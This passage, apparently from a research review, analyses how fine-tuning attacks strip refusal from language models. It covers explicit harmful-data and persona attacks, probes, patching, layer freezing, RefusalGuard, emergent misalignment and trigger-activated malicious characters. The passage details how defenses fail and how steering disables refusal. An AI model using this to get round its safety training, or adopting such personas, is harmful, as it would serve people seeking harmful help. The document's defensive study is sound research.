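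This explanation does not easily account for the probe results, in which the persona model loses almost no signal. It would fit them better if the loss of signal appeared only late in training. Comparing earlier checkpoints, at a harmfulness score of 2 or 3, would help, as would matching the models on the gap between refusal and compliance words. The case for separate routes would be considerably stronger if the explicit attack damaged layers 18 to 23 before compliance became common and the identity-shifting attack never damaged them.

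The design also does not show which property of the data causes the difference, because the attacks differ in two ways. The explicit attack uses harmful requests without a persona, and the identity-shifting attack uses harmless requests with one. The missing control is benign fine-tuning, which uses harmless requests without a persona and which Leong and colleagues did not study. If benign fine-tuning also left the probe intact and shifted all prompts equally, the absence of harmful requests would explain the difference better than the persona. Testing harmful requests with the persona would complete the comparison.

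These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, with one small dataset for each attack. Leong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model, but argue that Llama-2's strong safety training makes it a credible case. That training does make Llama-2 a good model for studying how refusal breaks, though it may also make it unusual. Its refusals open in very similar ways, and a model with more varied refusals could spread the decision to refuse across more layers.

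### Whether different routes need different defenses

Leong and colleagues conclude that "diverse defense mechanisms are required" to deal with the attacks. This would follow if every defense had to act where the attacks differ, but none of the measurements support that premise, and several are evidence against it. Both attacks promote agreeable openings through late attention and the last MLP, suppress the same eight words, and leave the harm signal readable in the middle layers. A single defense could in principle rely on any of these shared features.

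*No Two Devils Alike* proposes using probes in layers 14 to 16 to detect harmful requests to a fine-tuned model, because these probes remain accurate after both attacks. Such a detector would rely on the step that both attacks leave intact, so defenders would not need to know which attack had taken place. Leong and colleagues also warn that steering a model toward refusal in its earlier layers may fail after either attack, because the upper layers of attacked models override it.

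A training-time defense provides more direct evidence. In the same 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning objective so that the model's probabilities for the first five tokens of an answer stayed close to those of the aligned model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this cut the attack success rate from 88.9% to 4.6% for explicit harmful examples and from 79.5% to 8.1% for identity-shifting ones. On Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the rates fell from 81.6% to 1.9% and from 83.6% to 9.1%. The identity-shifting attack kept slightly more of its effect in both models, but the same constraint prevented most of the damage from each attack. An attack has to change the start of the answer whatever route it takes through the layers, and the constraint limits that change. The defense works only where a provider controls the training, so it doesn't protect against someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights.

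The effectiveness of other defenses may well depend on the attack's internal route. *Representation Noising* (2024) reports that a method for removing harmful information from Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations lowered its harmfulness score after the identity-shifting attack only from 4.2 to 3.4. One would expect such a small reduction if the persona bypasses the harm signal, though a single comparison is weak evidence.

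A sharper test would be to copy the aligned model's MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 into each attacked model. If Leong and colleagues are right, this should restore many refusals after the explicit attack and few after the identity-shifting one. They did not run this experiment. The predicted result would show that at least one repair needs to fit the attack, but not that every defense does.

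## What harmful examples leave intact, and where the damage moves

Lee and colleagues ran a related patching experiment in September 2026, on newer models and only for the explicit harmful attack. They copied the aligned model's whole activation at one layer into the attacked model, rather than the MLP outputs of a few layers, and found a depth at which this restores refusal. When they repeated the attack with every layer up to that depth protected, the models still lost nearly all their refusals through changes in other layers. The same harmful data can therefore break refusal by more than one route, which makes it harder to match each kind of data to its own route.

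They attacked six models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Tulu-3-8B (built on the same Llama base), OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and repeated every run with three random seeds. They left out Mistral-7B because it refused only 16% to 18% of harmful requests before any attack.

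Lee and colleagues scored refusal and harm separately. They counted an answer as a refusal if it had a standard refusal phrase near the start and wasn't garbled, and they used Llama Guard 3 to classify each answer as safe or unsafe. The two scores conflicted for 9,653 of 91,090 answers, and 92% of those had no refusal phrase but were rated safe.

### Harmful prompts still score higher, but below the old threshold

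Lee and colleagues fitted a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts at each of four depths in each aligned model, between 30% and 75% of the way up, using activations at the last prompt token. They used 200 prompts of each kind from the same dataset, then applied the probe to the attacked model without refitting it. On Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was between 0.892 and 0.997, regardless of the number of harmful fine-tuning examples. Across all six models after 100 examples, it was between 0.750 and 0.995. A classifier that uses only word frequencies scores 0.834 to 0.846 on these prompts, and the probe scored higher in 67 of 72 combinations of model, layer and seed.

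These numbers are somewhat inflated, because the probe was tested on the same prompts it was fitted on and only the model had changed. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with new prompts, the probe's AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942. Word frequencies alone gave 0.813, so at the low end the probe was barely better.

The probe's threshold worked much less well. On an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts, its accuracy was at most 60% in 49 of the 72 combinations, where guessing gives 50%. A uniform shift in the scores can cause this. In the earlier example of six prompts, lowering every score by 0.5 left the AUROC unchanged but put all the harmful prompts below the threshold. Lowering the threshold by the same amount would undo the effect.

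Something close to this happened in the attacked models. The old threshold was less accurate the further the average score had moved, with a rank correlation of −0.80. A test with two harmful prompts for every harmless one also shows the direction of the movement. The old threshold's accuracy on that test fell to between 33% and 39% in several cases. Labeling every prompt harmless would score 33% and labeling every prompt harmful would score 67%, so the activations had moved toward the harmless side. Openly harmful examples cause this shift in these models, but the Llama-2 experiments left open whether the persona does.

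A defender can partly correct for the shift using only harmless prompts, by resetting the probe's threshold so that it flags about 5% of them. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the probe's average balanced accuracy on new prompts from 60% to 71%, though it made some cases worse. Even when the correction works, the probe only detects harmful requests and does not make the model refuse them.

### Base models separate the same prompts

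A high AUROC after an attack may not mean that part of the safety training survived, because probes can separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in models that never had any. Lee and colleagues fitted new probes to the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and both OLMo-2 models, which have had no safety training, and gave each base model the same input tokens as its aligned counterpart. The AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 for the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned models. Alignment raised it by between 0.026 and 0.043.

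Most of what the probe detects was therefore present before safety training began. A model that predicts text well has to represent what a request is about, and harmful requests tend to be about different things than harmless ones. It would be surprising if fine-tuning on a hundred examples erased this knowledge. So if a probe can still separate harmful from harmless requests after an attack, that is very little evidence that safety training survived. Likewise, a probe that works after two different attacks is weak evidence that the attacks spare the same part of the safety mechanism.

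### The depth at which refusal returns

To find where refusal breaks, Lee and colleagues replaced the attacked model's activations with the aligned model's, one layer at a time, at every prompt token and each new answer token. The layers above the replaced one kept their attacked weights, so if the model refuses, those layers can still turn the aligned model's activations into a refusal.

Refusal returns abruptly as the patch moves to later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B after 100 harmful examples, a patch at layer 12 restores at most 5% of refusals, one at layer 15 restores 77% to 91%, and one at layer 18 restores 90% to 93%, close to the aligned model's own rate of 92% to 96%. Lee and colleagues define the recovery depth as the earliest tested layer where a patch restores at least half as much refusal as a patch at the last layer. After 100 examples, this depth is 47% to 81% of the way through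 the model, depending on the model tested. In all six models it is greater after 100 examples than after the smallest number that made the attack work, and in Llama-3.1-8B it rises from 38% to 53%.

Copying in a whole activation is a crude intervention that might derail a harmful answer regardless of where the activation came from. To test this, Lee and colleagues also copied activations from other prompts. Activations from a harmless prompt restored at most 10% of refusals, while those from a different harmful prompt restored about half through the middle layers and nearly all at layer 27. So the patch carries something specific to the request, along with a general disposition to refuse that works for any harmful request once it reaches the upper layers.

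### Protecting those layers does not stop the attack

If a clean activation at layer 15 is enough for refusal, a provider could, as a defense, freeze the layers up to about layer 15 during fine-tuning so that the activation stays clean.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, had proposed a defense of this kind. During fine-tuning, they kept fixed a short block of middle layers that seemed most important for telling malicious questions from normal ones. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the block runs from layer 6 to layer 14. They located it partly by comparing activations for pairs of prompts. According to Baek's seminar slides on the paper, pairs of one normal and one malicious question begin to differ clearly from pairs of normal questions in the middle layers, and this seems to result from alignment. Alignment may amplify a distinction that the base model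 already makes, which would be consistent with the base-model probes. A probe can detect a difference too small to show up in the similarity between whole activations.

Lee and colleagues froze a longer stretch of layers, from the first layer up to each model's recovery depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, this covered 18 of the 32 layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, that model refused 0% to 1% of harmful requests, and none of the other five models refused more than 3%. Freezing also failed under full fine-tuning, so the failure isn't specific to LoRA. They also tested the layer blocks that Li and colleagues had published for four of the models. After fine-tuning with those blocks frozen, the four models refused between 0% and 19% of harmful requests, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere worked about as well.

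These results seem to contradict Li and colleagues, who report that their method largely preserves safety. Lee and colleagues point out that the original tests used backdoor data, which plants a hidden trigger, or ordinary instructions. However, Baek's slides list four kinds of fine-tuning data, including openly harmful data. If the slides are right, the kind of data can't fully explain the difference. The number of harmful examples might explain it, because freezing does help when there are few.

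Freezing also changed how the models failed. Llama Guard rated 89% to 92% of the frozen Llama-3.1-8B's answers unsafe, about as many as without freezing. For OLMo-2-13B, the unsafe share was only 23% to 63% with freezing, compared with 89% to 95% without it. Across the six models, the share of answers that contained no refusal phrase but were still safe rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of these answers contained a legal or ethical warning. When asked for a program to steal a company's data, the frozen Llama restated the request and added that doing so is illegal and unethical. The attack had removed the refusal phrases but left some of the safe behavior, which a count of refusal phrases would miss.

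### Where the damage goes

Lee and colleagues then patched the models they had attacked with layers frozen. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, they tried several boundaries:

| Layers frozen during the attack | Recovery depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0–27 | at least 30 in every run |

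Some of this movement is unavoidable. The aligned and attacked models are identical below the boundary, so a patch there changes nothing and the recovery depth must lie above it. In the other five models, refusal mostly returned two to four layers above the boundary (up to nine in Qwen2.5-14B), which may reflect little more than this constraint. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the attack could have done its damage at layer 18 when layers 0 to 17 were frozen, but patching at layers 18, 21 and 24 had almost no effect. The attacked layers above each patch overrode the clean activation, which they had not done when the attack could change every layer.

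A patch in the opposite direction supports this account. When Lee and colleagues copied activations from the restricted attack into the aligned Llama at layer 28, refusal fell from at least 93% to zero. Activations from a model fine-tuned on harmless data lowered it only to 78% to 85%. So the attacked model's upper layers produce activations that are enough to prevent refusal, and most of that effect doesn't come from fine-tuning in general.

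At the tightest boundary in the table, the new route involved a smaller overall change to the weights. The total update was 0.55 times the size of the unrestricted attack's, although each matrix that could still change moved 1.57 times as much on average.

The damage can also move to lower layers. When only the bottom four layers were trained, 100 harmful examples reduced refusal to 32% or less in all six models, and Llama Guard rated 50% to 95% of the answers unsafe. When only the top four were trained, refusal collapsed in five models, while the sixth, OLMo-2-13B, kept 57% to 69% of its refusals. But three of the five gave unsafe answers at most 28% of the time. At least in those three models, training the upper layers seems to act more on the words of refusal, and training the lower layers more on whatever leads the model to withhold help.

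### When freezing does help

Freezing the early layers preserves refusals when there are few harmful examples. After fine-tuning on five examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused 91% to 96% of the time with layers 0 to 17 frozen, compared with 0% to 5% without freezing. Freezing the last 18 layers instead left the refusal rate at only 16% to 24%, so the position of the frozen layers matters. Llama's protection still held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. With 25 examples, OLMo-2-7B was still well protected, while Tulu and Qwen kept roughly a fifth to three fifths of their refusals.

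In practice, a customer's data may contain some harmful material by accident. Lee and colleagues simulated this with 100 training examples, most of them for a legitimate task. When 5% were harmful, the frozen Llama refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and still learned the task. When 15% were harmful, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing is therefore a reasonable precaution against accidental contamination, but it doesn't protect against someone who can add more harmful examples.

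These results also suggest that harmful fine-tuning removes refusal more easily through the middle layers, though an attack may not depend on them. A handful of examples removes refusal when the middle layers are trainable but not when they are frozen, while a hundred examples remove it either way.

### Removing the largest part of the update

A defender who has both the original and the attacked weights can try to repair the damage afterward. Any weight update can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each with one input direction $v_i$, one output direction $u_i$ and a size $\sigma_i$, in order from largest to smallest. Lee and colleagues subtracted the two largest pieces from the update to each matrix:

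$$\Delta W' = \Delta W - \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} - \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top}$$

In four models, after short attacks that changed only the attention weights, subtracting the two largest pieces of the update brought refusal back to between 76% and 100%. Subtracting two randomly chosen pieces never brought it above 26%. This comparison doesn't show that the attack's effect on refusal is concentrated in two directions, because the two largest pieces held more than half of the update's squared size and the random pieces were not matched for size. Subtracting most of an update comes close to restoring the original weights, so it is not very specific by the standard set out earlier for repair tests.

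The repair's success also depends on how the attack was trained. On Llama-3.1-8B, the repair weakened considerably when training ran longer or changed more of the weight matrices, though neither change was meant to evade it. An attacker who knew about the repair defeated it completely. Lee and colleagues tried to predict such failures from the shape of the update, using 75 harmless fine-tunes of the same model as a reference. Their detector flagged three of 14 failures, and ten of the 11 it missed were ordinary harmful attacks whose updates had much the same shape as harmless ones. The overall shape of an update is evidently a poor guide to whether it disables refusal, let alone by which route.

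### A refusal subspace that weakens and turns

Lee and colleagues measured whether refusal comes back. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, instead measured what happens to the directions associated with refusal. They started from the finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that several directions can mediate refusal, and extracted a small set of them from the aligned model. Let $B_0$ hold $k$ such directions as orthonormal columns, and let $h(x)$ be the activation for a harmful prompt. Their two main measures are

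$$m(x) = \lVert B_0^{\top} h(x)\rVert_2, \qquad \text{drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^{\top} B_t\rVert_*$$

The projection $m$ is the length of the part of the activation that lies in the aligned model's refusal subspace. To measure drift, Asif and Amiri extract a new set of refusal directions, $B_t$, from the model during fine-tuning. The starred norm adds up the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces, so the drift is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they are at right angles.

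For example, suppose the refusal subspace is spanned by the first two axes in three dimensions. An activation of $(3, 4, 2)$ has a projection of length 5. If fine-tuning moves it to $(1.8, 2.4, 5)$, the projection shrinks to 3, even though the whole activation gets longer. Suppose also that the new refusal subspace still contains the first axis, but its other direction has tilted 60 degrees toward the third axis. The two cosines are then 1 and 0.5, and the drift is $1 - 1.5/2 = 0.25$.

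Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples. As training went on, harmful prompts projected less onto the original subspace, the subspace itself turned away from its starting position, and the attack success rate rose. This happened with both LoRA and a method that learns edits to the activations instead of changing the weights. They give exact figures for a longer run, in which the projection fell to 0.68 of its original size and the drift reached 0.31, but they call this run "standard fine-tuning" and don't say what data it used. Its attack success rate ended at 41%, well below the 69% to 75% they report after ten harmful examples, so the projection and drift figures shouldn't be read as measurements of the explicit harmful attack.

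The weaker projection is consistent with the shift toward the harmless side that Lee and colleagues found. The drift is harder to interpret because refusal directions are hard to estimate in a model that rarely refuses, so part of the apparent rotation could be estimation error. Extracting the subspace twice from the aligned model, with different prompts each time, would give a baseline for that error.

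A weaker projection onto the refusal direction also may not be the cause of the lost refusals. Lee and colleagues tried to reverse the weakening by adding the aligned model's refusal direction back into attacked models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best version brought refusal to only 37%. In Qwen2.5-14B, refusal reached 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests. They also took the difference between the aligned and attacked activations and restored only its main direction. This recovered 89% to 100% of the full patch's effect in OLMo-2-13B, but only 0% to 39% in Llama-3.1-8B. What the attack removes seems to be nearly one-dimensional in OLMo but not in Llama. Repairing Llama along all of Asif and Amiri's directions might work better than repairing it along one.

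Their own defense, RefusalGuard, tries to prevent the loss. It freezes the model's weights, learns small edits that change each activation $h$ to $\tilde h$, and penalizes the part of each edit that lies in the refusal subspace:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert B_0B_0^{\top}(\tilde h - h)\rVert_2^2$$

RefusalGuard does not restrict edits in any other direction. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had attack success rates of 0.9% to 3.0% on three benchmarks with RefusalGuard, compared with 67.5% to 75% with LoRA. But RefusalGuard did somewhat worse than LoRA on other tasks. Llama's accuracy on grade-school math problems was 67% with RefusalGuard and 76% with LoRA.

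The near-zero rates overstate the protection. In the same results, 21% to 33% of the protected Llama's answers received the maximum or near-maximum harmfulness score. The share was 66% to 69% with LoRA, so RefusalGuard clearly helps, but the protected model gives severely harmful answers far more often than the 1% of the time it is recorded as failing to refuse. The attack success and refusal rates add up to 100%, which suggests that every answer classed as a refusal counted as safe, perhaps including some that began with a refusal and then helped. On one benchmark, a rival method called RepBend had a higher attack success rate than RefusalGuard (10.5% against 2.0%) but fewer severely harmful answers (26.5% against 33%).

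The comparison with LoRA is also imperfect because RefusalGuard changes the training method as well as adding the penalty. In runs that varied only the penalty, the attack success rate was 41% without it, 12% with a moderate penalty and 7% with a strong one. A measure of usefulness fell slightly, from 0.781 to 0.749. These figures seem to come from the run with unstated data, but they make it more plausible that movement within the refusal subspace contributes to the damage, because restricting that movement reduces the damage.

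RefusalGuard had a similar effect on benign fine-tuning. After training on math, medical questions or general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 33% to 39.5% of harmful requests with LoRA and 3.5% to 5.5% with RefusalGuard. So harmful and harmless data may both weaken refusal partly by moving activations in this subspace. However, Asif and Amiri's attack used a fixed set of ten harmful examples and did not adapt to the penalty. The protection might not hold against an attack that did, since in the freezing experiments a defense that stopped a few examples failed against more.

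### Why the Llama-2 probes lost the signal

Leong and colleagues found that probes on Llama-2-7B-Chat lost much of their accuracy above layer 19 after the model was fine-tuned on ten harmful examples. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a hundred, and their probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones at layers 19 and 24. A shifted threshold can't explain the difference, because Leong and colleagues saw a fall in AUROC as well as F1, and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

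The choice of layers explains little of the difference between the two studies. Lee and colleagues didn't probe the top quarter of each model and would have missed damage confined to it, but the drop in Llama-2 begins well below that. Based on the number of harmful examples, we would expect the opposite result, since ten caused the drop in one study and a hundred didn't in the other. Example counts are only a rough measure of an attack's strength, though, because the two studies also trained differently. Differences in the models' age and safety training could explain the results, but no one in these experiments tested this by applying Lee and colleagues' probe to an attacked Llama-2.

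The most likely cause seems to be the probes. Leong and colleagues used a difference of averages, which may mainly detect the coming refusal (see the previous section). Lee and colleagues used logistic regression, which can give weight to small but reliable differences, such as subject matter. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by 10 along a refusal axis and by 2 along a subject axis. The difference of averages is $(10, 2)$, so a score along it depends almost entirely on refusal. If an attack turns the refusal axis into noise, that score becomes nearly useless, while a probe that relies more on subject matter still works.

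The base-model results favor this explanation. Models without any safety training separate these prompts with an AUROC above 0.9, so ten examples are unlikely to have erased the distinction from the upper half of Llama-2. More likely, the probe lost the refusal signal while the distinction survived in other directions. Running both probes at every layer of both attacked models would largely settle the question.

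Patching gives a second reason not to generalize from Llama-2. Leong and colleagues attributed the explicit attack's damage to MLPs in layers 18 to 23, which they thought blocked the refusal signal on its way up. In Llama-3.1-8B, an unrestricted attack also changes those layers, but they still produce refusals when given a clean activation from layer 15, so their changes alone do not block the signal. When the lower layers are frozen during fine-tuning, the upper layers do block it, much as Leong and colleagues described. Their account may therefore describe a route that harmful examples can take, but not the usual one.

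### The writable weights help decide the route

In the freezing experiments, Lee and colleagues kept the model and the kind of data the same and changed only which layers the attack could modify. The recovery depth in Llama-3.1-8B moved by 12 or 13 layers. Part of an attack's internal route therefore depends on which weights it can change rather than on its data.

Data may still matter a good deal. With nothing frozen, all three Llama runs had the same recovery depth, and freezing the first six layers didn't change it. Harmful examples seem to affect this model through one route by default, and an attacker's restrictions matter only once they block that route. An identity-shifting attack or a harmless dataset could have a different default route. Lee and colleagues didn't test either this way, and all their harmful examples came from a single dataset.

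A fair comparison of attacks thus has to train the same weights in each. If one study trains small additions to the attention weights and another trains the whole model, a difference in where refusal breaks could come entirely from which weights were trained. The comparison also has to use the same amount of data for each attack, because the recovery depth changes as harmful examples are added.

Relocation also means that blocking the route an attack takes is not enough if another is open, even when every attack would have taken the same one. Freezing failed against the same attack that Lee and colleagues had used to choose which layers to freeze. Leong and colleagues argued that attacks with different routes need different defenses, but it doesn't follow that one defense is enough for attacks that share a route.

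## How a changed persona affects refusal

The identity-shifting attack trains a model to play an obedient character, and in Llama-2 the harm signal remained after the attack. The attack may change only which character the model plays and leave the refusal mechanism intact. This would require the model to have a representation of the persona that is distinct from refusal but can override it. Two studies from 2026 found such representations, though neither fine-tuned a model on identity-shifting data. However, research on malicious characters has found that models trained to play them often still refuse.

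### Adding a compliant persona at layer 20

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) looked for a direction that represents a compliant persona in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran each model under eight instructions describing an expert who shares information freely and eight describing an evasive assistant, with 15 questions for each instruction. GPT-4o filtered out answers that were incoherent or out of character, which left about 200 samples in each set. Zhong and Li averaged the activations at the last prompt token for each set, then subtracted the evasive average from the compliant one. Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction in the same way, but by comparing harmful and harmless requests.

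They then added the resulting vector, $v$, to the residual stream at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful prompts. In further runs, they also erased each activation's component along $v$ or added the refusal direction back. The table shows how often the models refused.

| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
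| Persona added, then erased at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Persona added, then erased at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then erased at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then erased at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona added, random direction erased at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |

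Adding the persona nearly eliminated refusals in Llama and more than halved them in Qwen. But only 42.2% of the steered Llama's answers were harmful. Another 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful, usually because they were incoherent or off-topic. The steered model still answered all 50 harmless test questions coherently, so the steering hadn't simply broken it. Even so, steering reproduces the loss of refusal better than it reproduces the harmful answers seen after the identity-shifting attack, when about three quarters of Llama-2's answers got the maximum harmfulness score.

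Erasing $v$ at layer 20 brought Llama's refusal rate back to 96.8%. This is the headline result, but it is less informative than it looks, because Zhong and Li erased the direction immediately after adding it at the same layer. With $\hat v = v/\lVert v\rVert$, the two steps together give

$$(h + \alpha v) - \hat v\,\hat v^{\top}(h + \alpha v) = h - \hat v\,\hat v^{\top}h$$

The steering term $\alpha v$ cancels whatever its size, leaving an unsteered model without its natural component along $v$. That model refuses about as often as before. Erasing $v$ at layer 18 had no effect because the steering vector isn't added until layer 20.

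Erasing $v$ at layer 22 still restored Llama's refusal rate to 85.9%, so most of the persona's effect on refusal depended on that one direction two layers after it entered. Erasing $v$ at layer 24 restored the rate only to 49.8%, presumably because the layers in between had already passed the persona's influence into other directions. Erasing a random direction at layer 22 did not restore refusals. This control is lenient because a random direction hardly overlaps with $v$, but it rules out the possibility that erasing any direction would bring refusals back.

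Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts late, on the expression of a refusal that the model has already computed. Part of this conclusion follows from their choice of layer, because a vector added at layer 20 can't affect earlier layers. Adding the persona at layer 5 or 10 and then erasing it at different depths would better test where it acts.

Zhong and Li's second argument for a late effect is that adding the refusal direction at layer 14 failed to restore refusals, while adding it at layers 22 and 24 partly succeeded. But something else seems to have gone wrong in the layer-14 run. Llama Guard rated 98.1% of Llama's answers unsafe, yet a GPT-4o judge gave them an average score of 0.01 for harmful information, on a scale from 0 to 3. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding the direction early may cause a separate failure. Their experiment therefore shows that a compliant persona can switch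 off refusal from layer 20 onward, but not whether personas normally act there.

The persona direction only partly opposes the refusal direction. At layer 20 their cosine is −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, where exact opposites would have −1. Zhong and Li take this to exclude direct cancellation, but a long persona vector could still push the activation far against refusal. For example, a vector of length 15 with a cosine of −0.18 moves it 2.7 units. Whether that is enough to stop the model refusing depends on how far harmful prompts lie from the point where refusal stops, which Zhong and Li didn't report. They could have tested for direct cancellation by steering with only the part of $v$ at right angles to the refusal direction.

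Some overlap was likely from the start, because several of the evasive instructions tell the model to refuse. The vector may represent willingness to answer as much as it represents a character.

### Correcting the persona and the refusal together

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied personas set by the prompt, using jailbreaks that ask the model to answer in character. Their main model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, carries information between tokens in a recurrent state instead of using a transformer's attention. They defined the persona direction as the change that the role-play text makes to activations on harmful prompts. In Falcon-Mamba, this direction has a cosine of −0.30 with the refusal direction.

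The two corrections tested were strengthening the refusal direction and suppressing the persona direction. The table shows the attack success rate for role-play in Falcon-Mamba and for a stronger persona prompt in Mistral-7B, a transformer.

| Correction | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Suppress persona | 79.5% | 96.0% |
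| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

Suppressing the persona did almost nothing by itself but helped a lot when refusal was also strengthened. Simply adding the two effects can explain this. If a prompt's refusal margin is −4 and the two corrections add 3 and 2, the model refuses only when both are applied. The benefit also varies in size. The 5.0% comes from a single run, and on ordinary role-play the combined correction lowered Mistral's rate only from 86.0% to 51.0%.

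Stronger refusal is not enough because the persona seems to keep affecting the answer after its first words. When Bosco and Srinivasan strengthened refusal at several layers of Falcon-Mamba, 169 of 200 answers opened with a disclaimer that sounded like a refusal, up from 13. Yet 30% of the answers were still harmful, some because the model returned to its persona after the disclaimer. The identity-shifted Llama-2 similarly returned to harmful content after a 50-token refusal prefix.

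The two directions are nearly orthogonal at the attention output of Mistral and Llama-3.1-8B (cosines from −0.11 to 0.17) but strongly aligned in the residual stream (0.52 to 0.76). The combined correction failed completely in Mistral's residual stream, where erasing the persona also cancels the added refusal.

These cosines are positive, whereas Zhong and Li found a cosine of −0.18 in the residual stream of the same Llama model. The signs probably differ because the two studies use "persona" to mean different things. Role-play text around a harmful request may resemble harmful content, which would move activations toward refusal. Consistent with this, Llama answered only 1% of requests under the stronger persona prompt. The two directions are therefore not interchangeable, and only a measurement on an attacked model could show whether either matches the persona that an identity-shifting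 attack creates.

*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that, at the start of a conversation, models given a persona followed more harmful requests than the plain assistant but also refused more harmless ones. An increase in the general tendency to comply, $c$ in the toy margin $G = ah - c$, would have reduced both kinds of refusal. An unconditionally obedient persona may be closer to that simple case than the average persona is.

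### The missing test on identity-shifting data

The steering results may carry over to fine-tuning. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector $b$ to the residual stream. If $b = \alpha v$ for some persona direction $v$, this is equivalent to steering. In the identity-shifted Llama-2, harmful and harmless prompts shifted equally, which would fit a constant vector, but Leong and colleagues didn't measure the direction of the shifts.

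No published study seems to have made that measurement since. It would require finding a compliant-persona direction in an aligned model, fine-tuning the model on identity-shifting data, and measuring how far its activations move along that direction. Researchers could then erase the direction from the attacked model to see whether refusals return. Repeating the test after the explicit harmful attack would show whether the persona direction is specific to identity-shifting data or part of any loss of refusal.

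A changed persona may well matter less to refusal than the term implies. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) presents overfitting on ten benign examples as a way to remove refusals, and overfitting doesn't require a change of persona.

### Bad characters that still refuse

Fine-tuning can also give a model a worse character while leaving most of its refusals in place. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on code with security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that was presented as educational in the prompts, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

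Models trained to comply with harmful requests accepted many more of them than the insecure-code models did, but the insecure-code models gave many more misaligned answers to ordinary questions. If emergent misalignment were just a loss of refusal, the same models should have done worse on both tests.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, made a similar comparison at OpenAI. They tested a version of GPT-4o that the company had trained to answer every request but never trained to refuse harmful ones. On 44 prompts meant to elicit malicious answers, its misalignment score was 7%, and the misalignment was confined to a few areas. About half of its misaligned answers recommended suicide to people who had asked for help with a personal problem, and most of the rest were insults or reckless instructions. Fine-tuning on bad advice, for instance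 about health or car maintenance, made this model broadly misaligned, about as much as it did the safety-trained GPT-4o. So a model that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily malicious, and safety training didn't protect against broad misalignment in these tests.

The opposite combination is also possible. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior on prompts outside each dataset's subject. Because models start from different rates, they expressed each change as a share of the largest increase possible:

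$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

For example, a rise from 10% to 55% gives a $\Delta$ of 0.5. Averaged over behaviors and datasets, $\Delta$ was between 0.20 and 0.57 in six of the eight models. The average refusal rate changed much less, ranging from a fall of 6.3 percentage points in one model to a rise of 3.8 in another.

These averages may hide a larger fall on openly harmful requests, because many of the test prompts give a model no reason to refuse. Counting refusals also misses much of the change in a model's behavior. In Ministral-3-14B, the model with the 6.3-point fall, dangerous content rose by 0.64 on the same scale. Much of that rise must have come from prompts the model used to answer safely without refusing.

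Emergent misalignment is also less consistent than the first reports suggested. Training on the insecure-code dataset produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions Betley and colleagues had used, although it increased discriminatory answers. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed after training on any dataset, perhaps because LoRA adapted only part of its unusual architecture. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually prevented misalignment.

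In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at refusal. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B to show a malicious character only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the models refused 95% and 97% of harmful requests, respectively. With the trigger and a request framed to suit the character, they gave usable harmful help 89% and 95% of the time. The training data included benign answers to prompts without the trigger, which probably helped preserve refusals when the trigger was absent.

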